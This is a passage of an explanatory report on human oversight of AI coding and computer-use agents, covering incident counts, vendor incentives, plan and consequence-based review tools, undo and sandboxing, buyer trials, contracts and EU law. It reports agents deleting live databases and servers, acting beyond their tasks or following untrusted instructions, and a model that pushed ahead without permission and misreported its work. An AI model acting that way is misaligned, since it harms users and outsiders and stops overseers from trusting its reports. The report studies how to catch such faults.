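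Smaller companies can pass losses on in the same way. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, said that a Cursor agent had deleted its entire live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, so nobody watching the agent could have interrupted it in time. PocketOS's customers presumably needed the data to rent out cars. An unsupervised agent also reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*), which would have hurt everyone who had worked on it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

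### What incident counts leave out

Such cases show what can happen but not how often. Several groups have collected them. *The Agent Incident Registry* has 487 records and separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by cause. The largest group, 82, began with instructions from an untrusted source. In 27, the agent took a high-impact action that would require a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope in a human process. In another 27 it went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or recipient. The last three groups make up about 40% of the total and are the kind of mistake that review is meant to catch. The classification doesn't show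 how many of them a reviewer would have caught.

The break-even rule uses *p*, a rate that can't be calculated from a list of incidents without knowing the number of agent runs. Cyera's 188 cases would mean damage about once in 5,300 runs if they came from a million runs, but about once in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. A rising number of incidents likewise shows little about whether *p* is rising if people are also using agents far more.

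The same gap makes it hard to compare settings. Suppose 90% of file deletions happened in full access mode. If 90% of all sessions used that mode, it would be no more dangerous than the others. If only 10% did, it would have 81 times as many deletions per session as the other modes. Sottiaux's statement that the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full access mode fits either case, although the sandbox gives an independent reason to think full access is riskier.

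Collections of failures can also make agents look worse than they are, because people rarely write a public report about an agent that failed and did no harm. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) finds data loss in 31.1% of the coding-agent failures it analyses and direct financial loss in 48 of them. In one failure, an agent spent eight hours deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 that didn't work. The paper concludes that agents "rarely fail safely", but most of the harmless failures are missing from its data.

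Incident counts also make the danger look smaller by omitting near misses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval prompts because they slowed their work. Two of their agents deleted tables from live databases. Both tables were temporary ones that a developer had meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost and the company didn't record a security incident. But the agents could just as easily have deleted an important table, and incident counts wouldn't have reflected that risk until one did.

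Vendors know roughly how many sessions run in each mode, so they could publish rates instead of counts. Rates would still miss some harm to outsiders, because that harm may not appear in the session.

### Whether losses correct the pull

Replit, Amazon and OpenAI all added protections after incidents. This counts against the premise that vendors bear none of the consequences of mistakes, since they would otherwise have had little reason to act. OpenAI's decision not to sell one product is the best evidence that vendors do bear some of them.

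On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks from start to finish without human help. If the commercial argument is right, a vendor would be especially keen to sell such a model.

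Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. False reports make unapproved actions more harmful, because the user may not discover the damage in time to undo it.

In July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 even though it too overstepped more often than its predecessor. After two months of complaints and embarrassing disclosures, OpenAI held back a model with a similar fault. This is consistent with losses changing a vendor's decisions, but the second model's faults may also have been much worse. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The decision was about how a model behaves with the autonomy it has, and it left open how much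 autonomy users may grant the next one.

A vendor learns of a serious, visible fault much sooner than a user learns the value of an ordinary check. In the first example, a user who answers 500 prompts uses $100 worth of time and prevents about $136 of harm on average. But there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 actions was harmful, so most users would conclude from experience that the prompts were a waste of time.

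Vendors constantly hear about needless questions because nearly every user runs into them, while very few run into destructive actions. Both are faults. OpenAI treats asking for confirmation when the task is already clear as worth monitoring, and tests for it alongside destructive actions.

Fixes may also be too narrow. After OpenAI's changes to Codex, a user called lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that an agent running a later model had wrecked a server he had asked it to reboot. He put the cost at more than $10,000. This is one unconfirmed complaint, but a safeguard against deleting the home folder wouldn't have prevented the damage he described.

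Contracts reduce the vendor's share of such losses. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at the fees paid over a fixed period, often a year, and exclude lost data and lost profits. Under a one-year cap, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $10,000 loss, or 2.4%, and nothing if the contract excluded lost data. With this cap, a perfect reviewer in the earlier example would save the vendor only about five cents per action, a quarter of what the review costs.

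The remaining pressure on developers is the risk to their reputation, which no contract can cap. That risk probably explains Replit's quick response better than any legal duty does. But a mistake damages a developer's reputation only if people hear about it, and the best-known victims were a founder and an investor who posted about their losses to large audiences. The AWS outage became public two months after it happened, and only because employees talked to a newspaper.

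Outsiders have the least influence. A driver whose rental booking disappears will probably blame the rental company, which may blame PocketOS, which may blame Cursor or Anthropic. Even with good records, it can be hard to show what the agent did. Under the scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, a log could prove that an agent ran a shell command without approval, but not which emails the command deleted.

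## How vendors can make review worth having

Vendors can make review more worthwhile by asking people for fewer decisions and choosing ones they can judge well. Vendors can also limit the damage from unnoticed mistakes, so that people need to review less. Many developers want agents that are bounded, observable and reversible, so these changes could also help sales.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to "remove inactive customers" from the live database that handles its orders. The agent decides that "inactive" means no order for two years and finds 4,800 such accounts. Forty of them hold unspent gift cards, which the shop still has to honour. With action approval, an employee would see a delete command with a date in it and would probably approve it, because it looks like what they asked for.

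### Before, during and after the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025.

| Form of oversight | When it happens | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the agent gets a task | Give the agent a database login that can't delete anything |
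| Co-planning | Before the agent starts this task | Agree with the agent on what "inactive" means |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Watch the commands and stop the agent if one looks wrong |
| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Check which accounts are gone |

The developers rarely watched their agents work. They mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, and those who noticed a problem midway found it hard to get the agent back on track. One developer would stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

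Approving actions requires attention during the work, when these developers were least inclined to give it. Planning and final review suited them better, but they took shortcuts in both. Some assumed that the agent had followed the plan, or that passing tests proved the code was correct. In the shop's case, a test that checks for 4,800 deletions would pass.

### Plans that people can question

Plan mode in a coding agent usually produces a long text, which the developer revises through chat. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about such plans. Six skimmed or rushed them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later.

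The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that makes the agent organise its plan for a reviewer. The agent lists its assumptions and marks those it has checked against the code. It also flags important decisions, names the alternatives it rejected and sets a test for each stage. Waypoint collapses details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a test. Assumptions stand unless the developer rejects them, which avoids another series of confirmation clicks.

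The shop's employee would see "inactive means no order for two years" marked as an assumption the agent had not confirmed. They would be much more likely to remember the gift cards after reading that than after reading a delete command.

Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with each method. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Developers made 67 of their 99 interventions with Waypoint.

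The count of interventions overstates Waypoint's advantage, because developers using ordinary plan mode often put several requests into one message. When the researchers split these up, they counted 83 requests and comments with Waypoint and 54 without. Compared with developers in ordinary plan mode, Waypoint's users made more requests about what the software should do or how to verify it (35 versus 13) and fewer about how the agent presented its plan. They made one of these substantive requests about every eight minutes, compared with every ten in ordinary plan mode. Because these rates are close, Waypoint seems to have helped mainly by getting people to review for longer.

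To see whether the results were better, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, but so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. The tests were too easy to reveal any benefit from planning. They also didn't cover the user interface, so one agent in the ordinary plan mode group passed despite completing only the server side and none of the planned web and mobile changes.

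Felder and colleagues found a clearer difference when they checked whether the agents had done what reviewers asked for. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode. However, six of the seven requests missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. Waypoint tells the agent to run each planned check and record the evidence, and this instruction may explain the difference better than the longer human review does. A vendor could add it without taking more of the user's time.

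Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised, though they scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Waypoint may have made them more confident without improving their understanding. Most had five years of experience or less, and none had worked on the software before, so a longer study of developers working on their own code could turn out differently.

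Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would cost. At $72 an hour, 9.8 extra minutes cost about $11.80, and the agent's work cost another $0.86. To pay for itself, Waypoint has to reduce the chance of a mistake by about 0.6 percentage points if the mistake would cost $2,000, or about 13 points if it would cost $100. The shop should probably spend the time before deleting 4,800 accounts, but not before correcting a typo. Fourteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one said he would use the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.

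### Fewer checks at better moments

A vendor can also group many small approvals into a few larger ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause. It compares the time a person would spend checking with the expected time the agent would lose redoing work after an undetected error.

The researchers had 48 people supervise agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a video game. People finished 13.5% faster with checks at the chosen points than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but only 2% when it came in the middle, and they added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

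The shop's agent could pause after a trial batch. If it marks 100 randomly chosen accounts for deletion and shows them to the employee, there is a 57% chance that at least one has a gift card. With 500 accounts the chance is 99%, but the employee would have to spot a gift card in 500 rows. The agent could make this much easier by listing accounts with money in them first.

### Approving a consequence

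Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a conventional approval prompt gives the user no reason to object.

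The study's 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. The chronological log and the consequence view contained the same facts, but the consequence view quoted the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
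|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it by consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. People did decide somewhat faster than with the log.

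For the shop, a consequence prompt might read: "You asked to remove inactive customers. This will permanently delete 4,800 accounts, 40 of which hold a total of $1,900 in gift cards." The employee doesn't need to understand database commands to see the problem.

Such prompts would be less useful for everyday actions, where unsafe requests are much rarer than they were in the study. Suppose 10 in 1,000 requests are unsafe, and people behave as the volunteers did. With the consequence view, people would stop about three more unsafe requests than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. Vendors should save these prompts for actions that could do serious damage.

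The prompt is also only as accurate as the software that works out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor that tracked where data came from and ignored the agent's own account. In a test, it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, two small models carried out unsafe actions in 13 of 240 attacks instead of 110, though they also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest letting the monitor block what it can identify and sending uncertain cases to a person. They haven't tested whether people would notice if the monitor's explanation was wrong.

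### Making mistakes cheaper

Review matters less when someone can undo a mistake. Instead of erasing the 4,800 accounts immediately, the shop's agent could hide them for 30 days before deleting them. If a customer complained about a missing gift card during that time, an employee could restore the account.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have saved the previous state, the person or agent undoing the action must have permission to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If the shop's system emails customers that their accounts are closed, restoring the accounts doesn't undo the emails.

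Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone added a row to a table that an agent had created. Removing the table returned the database exactly to its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. Similarly, if the shop restored the previous day's full backup, it would lose every order placed since then.

Labelling actions as reversible or irreversible doesn't by itself save reviewers much effort. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. To reduce prompts, vendors have to make more actions reversible.

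Undoing an agent's work is hardest when the agent works across several systems. The shop's agent might change the database, a settings file and an outside mailing service, each with its own way of undoing changes or none at all. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), researchers have not studied how to undo changes across such a mix. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes.

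A sandbox avoids some of these problems by keeping unapproved changes away from the live system. The agent could clean up a copy of the database without asking for approval, and the employee could then decide whether to apply the changes. Copying a large database is slow, but some databases can create a branch, which records only how the agent's version differs from the original. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database that lets agents try out changes to data and structure this way, though it was built for an agent's own memory rather than a shop's orders.

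A sandbox also lets a vendor offer both uninterrupted work and a meaningful final review. But customers may place orders while the agent works on the copy, so the system has to check each account again before it applies the deletion. The copy also contains real customer data, which the agent could still leak if it has internet access.

### Results that people can check

When an agent finishes a task, it usually gives the user a summary or a log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people use such records to find mistakes in three studies of 12 people each. In the first study, one participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

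The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

A good final review should therefore show people the result as well as the agent's description of it. After the cleanup, the shop's system could run its own query and show the number of accounts and the total value of gift cards before and after, along with a few of the affected accounts. If the value of gift cards has fallen by $1,900, the employee can see that something is wrong without reading the log. This only works if someone thinks to include gift cards in the check, which is another reason to discuss assumptions before the agent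 starts.

Choosing better moments to involve people may also help more than improving displays. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises a more basic problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer." To supervise an agent well, people have to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and remain sceptical. They maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, but the agent now does most of it. The more the agent can do, the less prepared its supervisor will be when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

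An employee who used to tidy the shop's customer records by hand would probably know about the gift cards, but someone who has only ever approved the agent's plans might not.

According to the paper, training could also make the problem worse. If a vendor treats approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve anything that reads well will teach the model to write plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without the vendor intending it, because the training data don't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones.

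Much of the paper's evidence comes from older forms of automation and from people who use chatbots to study or write. Its evidence on agents is largely interviews and developers' own accounts. Felder and colleagues cite a study in which people approved more and commented less as they saw more pull requests written by agents. Declining skill could explain that, but so could boredom or well-founded trust in better agents. Anthropic's testers became less attentive within a single session, which is too short a time for them to have lost skill.

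A better test would compare people who had supervised agents for a year with similar people who had done the work themselves. Both groups would look for mistakes in the same work, without time pressure. The argument is plausible, but until someone runs this test, nobody will know how large the effect is.

The paper argues against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because agents are changing too fast and authorising a series of actions is harder than judging a search result. Faster progress may also mean fewer mistakes to catch, which would weaken the first point. But when mistakes are rare, people get less practice at catching them, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

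Proposed remedies for vendors include asking users to write down their own view before they see the agent's proposal, asking what evidence would change their mind before they approve something important, and letting them review related actions together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from granting approval.

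The paper collects these remedies from earlier research and doesn't test them on agents. Results from Zhou and colleagues support well-timed checks, and those from Hossain and colleagues support giving reviewers more context. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people keep their skills. The paper also notes early evidence that users dislike designs that stop them from relying too much on AI, which gives vendors a commercial reason to avoid such designs.

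The paper also suggests canaries, which are known errors planted in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. The shop might occasionally add an account with a recent order to the deletion list, and block the deletion if the employee approves it. Canaries directly measure how well review works, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If an employee catches 15 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The paper warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results to judge staff.

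### A fairer demonstration

An ordinary launch video won't show the benefit of an improved review process. The following format is a proposal based on the evidence about demonstrations and review, not an existing standard.

1. Someone outside the company chooses the tasks, and the vendor publishes unedited recordings of every run.
2. The vendor reports successes out of all attempts. A run that completes the task but damages something else counts as a failure.
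3. The vendor reports how many minutes people spent on each task, including writing the request, reviewing the work and repairing mistakes.
4. Some additional runs contain a planted error. The reviewers don't know which ones, and the vendor reports how many errors they catch and how many sound proposals they reject.

The invented figures in the table show what a vendor might report for 20 database updates and 10 additional runs with planted errors. Each failed update takes an hour to repair.

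| | Direct action | Plan review and output review |
|---|---|---|
| Successful updates | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Minutes spent on requests and review, per task | 3 | 8 |
| Minutes spent on repairs, per task | 9 | 3 |
| Total human minutes per task | 12 | 11 |
| Planted errors stopped | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Review saves an average of one minute per task over all 20 tasks, though a video of one successful update would make it look like a waste of five minutes. With only 20 tasks, the difference between 19 successes and 17 could be chance, but the difference in planted errors is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Planting errors also saves time, because if an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, a vendor would need about 1,000 ordinary runs to see ten such mistakes.

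Parts of this format already exist. Answer.AI published the results of all 20 tasks it gave Devin. Among vendors, Anthropic has reported how many planted commands its testers and its classifier stopped, but not alongside task success and human time. Zhou and colleagues planted errors and measured how long people took. Felder and colleagues reported review time, test results and costs for every plan. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that most benchmarks don't measure how well agents support human oversight.

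### Would a vendor adopt it alone?

A vendor with an unusually good review process would gain the most from publishing figures on it. Rivals could copy the look of its demo, but they couldn't match its figures without improving their products. Buyers might also wonder why other vendors don't publish theirs. The vendor would attract customers who know what to expect and are less likely to cancel after a month. Companies that already pay extra for audit logs and access controls are the most likely to care about the figures.

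A vendor that publishes honest figures risks looking worse than a rival that shows an edited video. If it reports 17 successes out of 20, its product seems worse than one shown in a single perfect run, even if the rival's agent usually fails. If it reports that reviewers caught 8 of 10 planted errors, journalists could focus on the two they missed. The vendor would also have to repeat the tests with each new model, while its rivals would only have to record another video.

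The format could also make a useful review process look pointless if the vendor measures the wrong thing. In the Waypoint study, all the results passed the main tests, and the new tool more than doubled the time spent on review. A demo showing only those two results would have made the ordinary plan mode look better. The tool's advantage appeared only when the researchers checked whether agents had followed the reviewers' requests.

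A vendor could reduce the risk by first running the demonstration privately for one large customer, on a copy of that customer's database and with the customer's staff as reviewers. The customer would learn how the agent performs on its own work, and a poor result wouldn't end up in a rival's advertising. But other buyers, including smaller customers, would still have to rely on the video.

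## What buyers, contracts and laws can require

A company can try an agent on its own work before signing a contract, without waiting for vendors to publish better figures, then give the agent more autonomy as results come in. Contracts and laws matter most where a trial can't help, as with rare accidents and harm to other people.

### Trying an agent before buying it

A company buying an agent should choose the trial tasks at random, for example from last quarter's log, and include the dull and badly described ones. A vendor would pick tasks that suit its agent, and an enthusiastic manager might do the same without meaning to. Answer.AI tried Devin on its own work but didn't choose the tasks at random.

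The people who would normally check the work should also check it in the trial, and someone should record how long they take. A finished task that damaged something else should count as a failure. Some faults appear only once the software is in use, so the company should keep counting failures for a few weeks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's developers completed 400 small tasks last quarter. The company draws a sample of 40 and gives all 40 to each of two agents, which work on separate copies of the code. One agent acts directly, while the other first shows a plan that a developer has to approve. A developer's time costs $72 an hour, and each failed task takes an hour to fix.

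| | Direct agent | Agent with plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken in the vendor's demonstration | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Vendor's charge per task | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Writing requests and checking, per task | 10 minutes, $12.00 | 14 minutes, $16.80 |
| Failed tasks in the trial | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Repairs, averaged over all tasks | 15 minutes, $18.00 | 6 minutes, $7.20 |
| Total cost per task | $32.00 | $27.00 |

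The direct agent looked more than twice as fast in the demonstration, but it costs $5 more per task. At 1,600 tasks a year, that is an extra $8,000 annually.

Which agent is cheaper depends on the cost of a failure. If repairs took 15 minutes instead of an hour, the direct agent would be about $3 cheaper per task. With hour-long repairs, the plan-reviewing agent has to fail at least 8 percentage points less often than the direct agent to be worth its extra cost. It failed 15 points less often in the trial, but with only 40 tasks, the true difference could plausibly be from zero to about 31 points. A careful buyer would test more tasks before signing a long contract.

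Feng and colleagues propose a method, "assisted evaluation", that could also show which kind of human involvement is worth paying for. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a person who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Suppose the company needs a 90% success rate, and an agent scores 75% alone, 78% with approvals and 92% when a developer comments on its plan. The approvals would add little, so the company should pay for plan review instead.

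Feng and colleagues designed the method to classify agents, not to guide purchases, and they acknowledge that repeated rounds are expensive. Repeating the rounds also gives the agent more chances to pass by luck, so a buyer should use new tasks in each round.

Like a demonstration, a trial will probably miss rare accidents. If one task in 1,000 ended in a $50,000 accident, accidents would cost an average of $50 per task, more than everything in the table combined. The company has to control that risk by limiting what the agent can access.

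### Extending autonomy by type of task

A trial can justify some autonomy at the start, and later results can justify more. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety, recommends that vendors use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default." More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but it is only advisory.

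The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. As a rough statistical rule, an agent that completes *n* tasks without an accident could still plausibly have a true accident rate as high as 3/*n*. A company might accept an average of $1 of accidental harm per task.

| Type of task | Cost of an accident | Highest acceptable accident rate | Accident-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a test environment | $20 | 5% | 60 |
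| Changing an internal tool | $200 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Changing a live database | $2,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

At 30 tasks of each type a week, the agent could earn autonomy in the test environment in two weeks and on internal tools in about five months. Earning it on the live database would take nearly four years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Reducing the cost of an accident makes more sense. If good backups cut that cost from $2,000 to $20, the agent would need only 60 clean tasks on the live database, the same as in the test environment.

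A clean record also means little unless somebody looks for accidents, including ones that affect colleagues or customers. The tests Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default arguably justified giving it that autonomy, but they measured how it performs in general, not on one company's database.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends in its governance framework for agents that companies require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. A company could keep those checkpoints even after it stops reviewing ordinary work.

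### Company-wide settings

*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that autonomy varies much more between developers than between types of work. A company that wants autonomy to depend on the task therefore has to set at least some of the limits centrally.

A buyer that doesn't choose a default gets the vendor's, which can change, as it did in Claude Code. Anthropic promised to email large customers' administrators before auto mode became their default. Team plans kept any default an administrator had already set, so companies that want to keep manual approval should choose it explicitly.

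Administrators can also add "hard deny" rules to auto mode, which instruct its classifier to block certain actions even when a user requests them. But the user can still switch out of auto mode or type the command by hand, so a company that wants a firm limit has to withhold the access those actions require.

Permissions can also differ by tool. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. Separate permissions match the harm each action could do much more closely than a single setting for the whole agent.

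The company can use its own records to adjust these limits. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions over one period included an action that auto mode blocked. A company could read a sample of such blocked actions to find out whether the classifier was preventing accidents or obstructing ordinary work. It would also have to sample allowed actions to find harmful ones that the classifier missed.

### What to put in the contract

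A large customer can negotiate terms that an individual subscriber can't. It could ask for notice before a default changes, logs that show who or what approved each action, and accident rates for each permission mode. The accident rates would help most with choosing a setting.

A large customer should look more closely at a contract's liability exclusions than at its liability cap. Suppose a company pays $200 a month for each of 100 developers. A cap of one year's fees would be $240,000, enough to cover the loss of most databases. But if the contract excludes lost data, the company might recover nothing. It could ask the vendor to accept liability for data loss when the agent acts outside its permissions, which the vendor is better placed to prevent.

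Such terms protect only the parties to the contract. If an agent wastes an employee's afternoon, that counts as a loss to the company that bought the agent, so the terms can cover it. The company's customers are not parties to the contract and would need separate promises.

### Certificates and codes of conduct

Smaller buyers might benefit more from an independent check that many of them could share. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, issued by a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit its agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. A new tool or a different working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

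These certificates, which are still only a proposal, would make claims of autonomy easier to compare, but they would show how much an agent involves its user, not whether that amount is sensible. An agent certified to ask for approval could still show users uninformative prompts. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that acts alone may be about as risky as one that needs only a simple approval to do the same thing. Certifiers would also have to reassess agents often, because models and default settings change frequently.

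Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and it would have to fail a task rather than work around a rule. This addresses the fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, which pushed ahead without permission. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code wouldn't cover other companies' models, even those used in Microsoft products.

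### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty to keep people in charge of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, vendors of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

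These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most coding agents probably won't be subject to the EU AI Act's extra duties. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents as AI systems, not as a separate category, and that the extra duties apply only to high-risk agents. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure but not writing software.

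An agent that works on important infrastructure isn't automatically high-risk either. In that area, the Act treats only safety components as high-risk, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The July regulation adds that systems meant solely for automation, convenience or helping users don't have a safety function. Amazon's Kiro, which reportedly caused a 13-hour outage by deleting part of a cloud service, would therefore probably not have been high-risk.

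The way vendors advertise a general-purpose agent can affect whether the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which includes the uses a vendor describes in its promotional material. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if the vendor presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the vendor's examples promote a high-risk use.

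For example, Manus's launch demo showed its agent screening résumés, and recruitment falls under employment, one of the eight areas. If a vendor launched an agent in Europe with the same demo after the duties took effect, the demo could help classify the agent as high-risk. Splitting the job among several agents might not avoid this, because the law firm Arthur Cox reads the guidelines as covering agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The vendor would have to build in effective oversight or advertise the agent more narrowly.

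A buyer can also take on the legal obligations of a system's provider by changing the system's purpose. This could happen if a company bought a coding agent and set it to rank job applicants.

The guidelines are a draft and won't bind anyone even when final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. National authorities would probably take them into account, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

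### Liability and insurance

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes vendors bear more of some losses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability by contract. Someone who lost $10,000 of eligible property to a defective agent could therefore recover far more than the $240 allowed by a contract that caps liability at one year's fees for a $20-a-month subscription.

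But the directive protects individuals, not companies. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. If a coding agent deleted someone's family photographs, the vendor might have to pay, but the directive wouldn't cover a company's database or files that a freelancer used partly for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the extra cost of renting another car after a booking disappears. The directive therefore applies to coding agents as products but doesn't cover most of the harm that people have reported from them.

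Insurers are also deciding which AI losses to cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions would make little difference to a claim for a deleted database, because standard general liability policies don't count electronic data as property. A company would have to look for that cover in its cyber or professional liability insurance.

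An insurance exclusion makes the company bear more of the loss, so under the break-even rule it has more reason to pay for review. Full insurance without conditions gives the company less reason to prevent an accident, because it expects to be compensated. An insurer could avoid this by charging less for agents that work in a sandbox, or by requiring tested backups, much as cyber insurers often require secure logins. But insurers still have little data for estimating how often agents fail.

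### Should the law require approval?

The main objection to legal rules on oversight is that they could force companies to use checks that don't work. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agents that work for hours without stopping. But its objection to approval prompts for every action is sound. Its testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, yet their reviews could still have satisfied a rule requiring human approval. Such a rule might also give companies less reason to pay for a better check.

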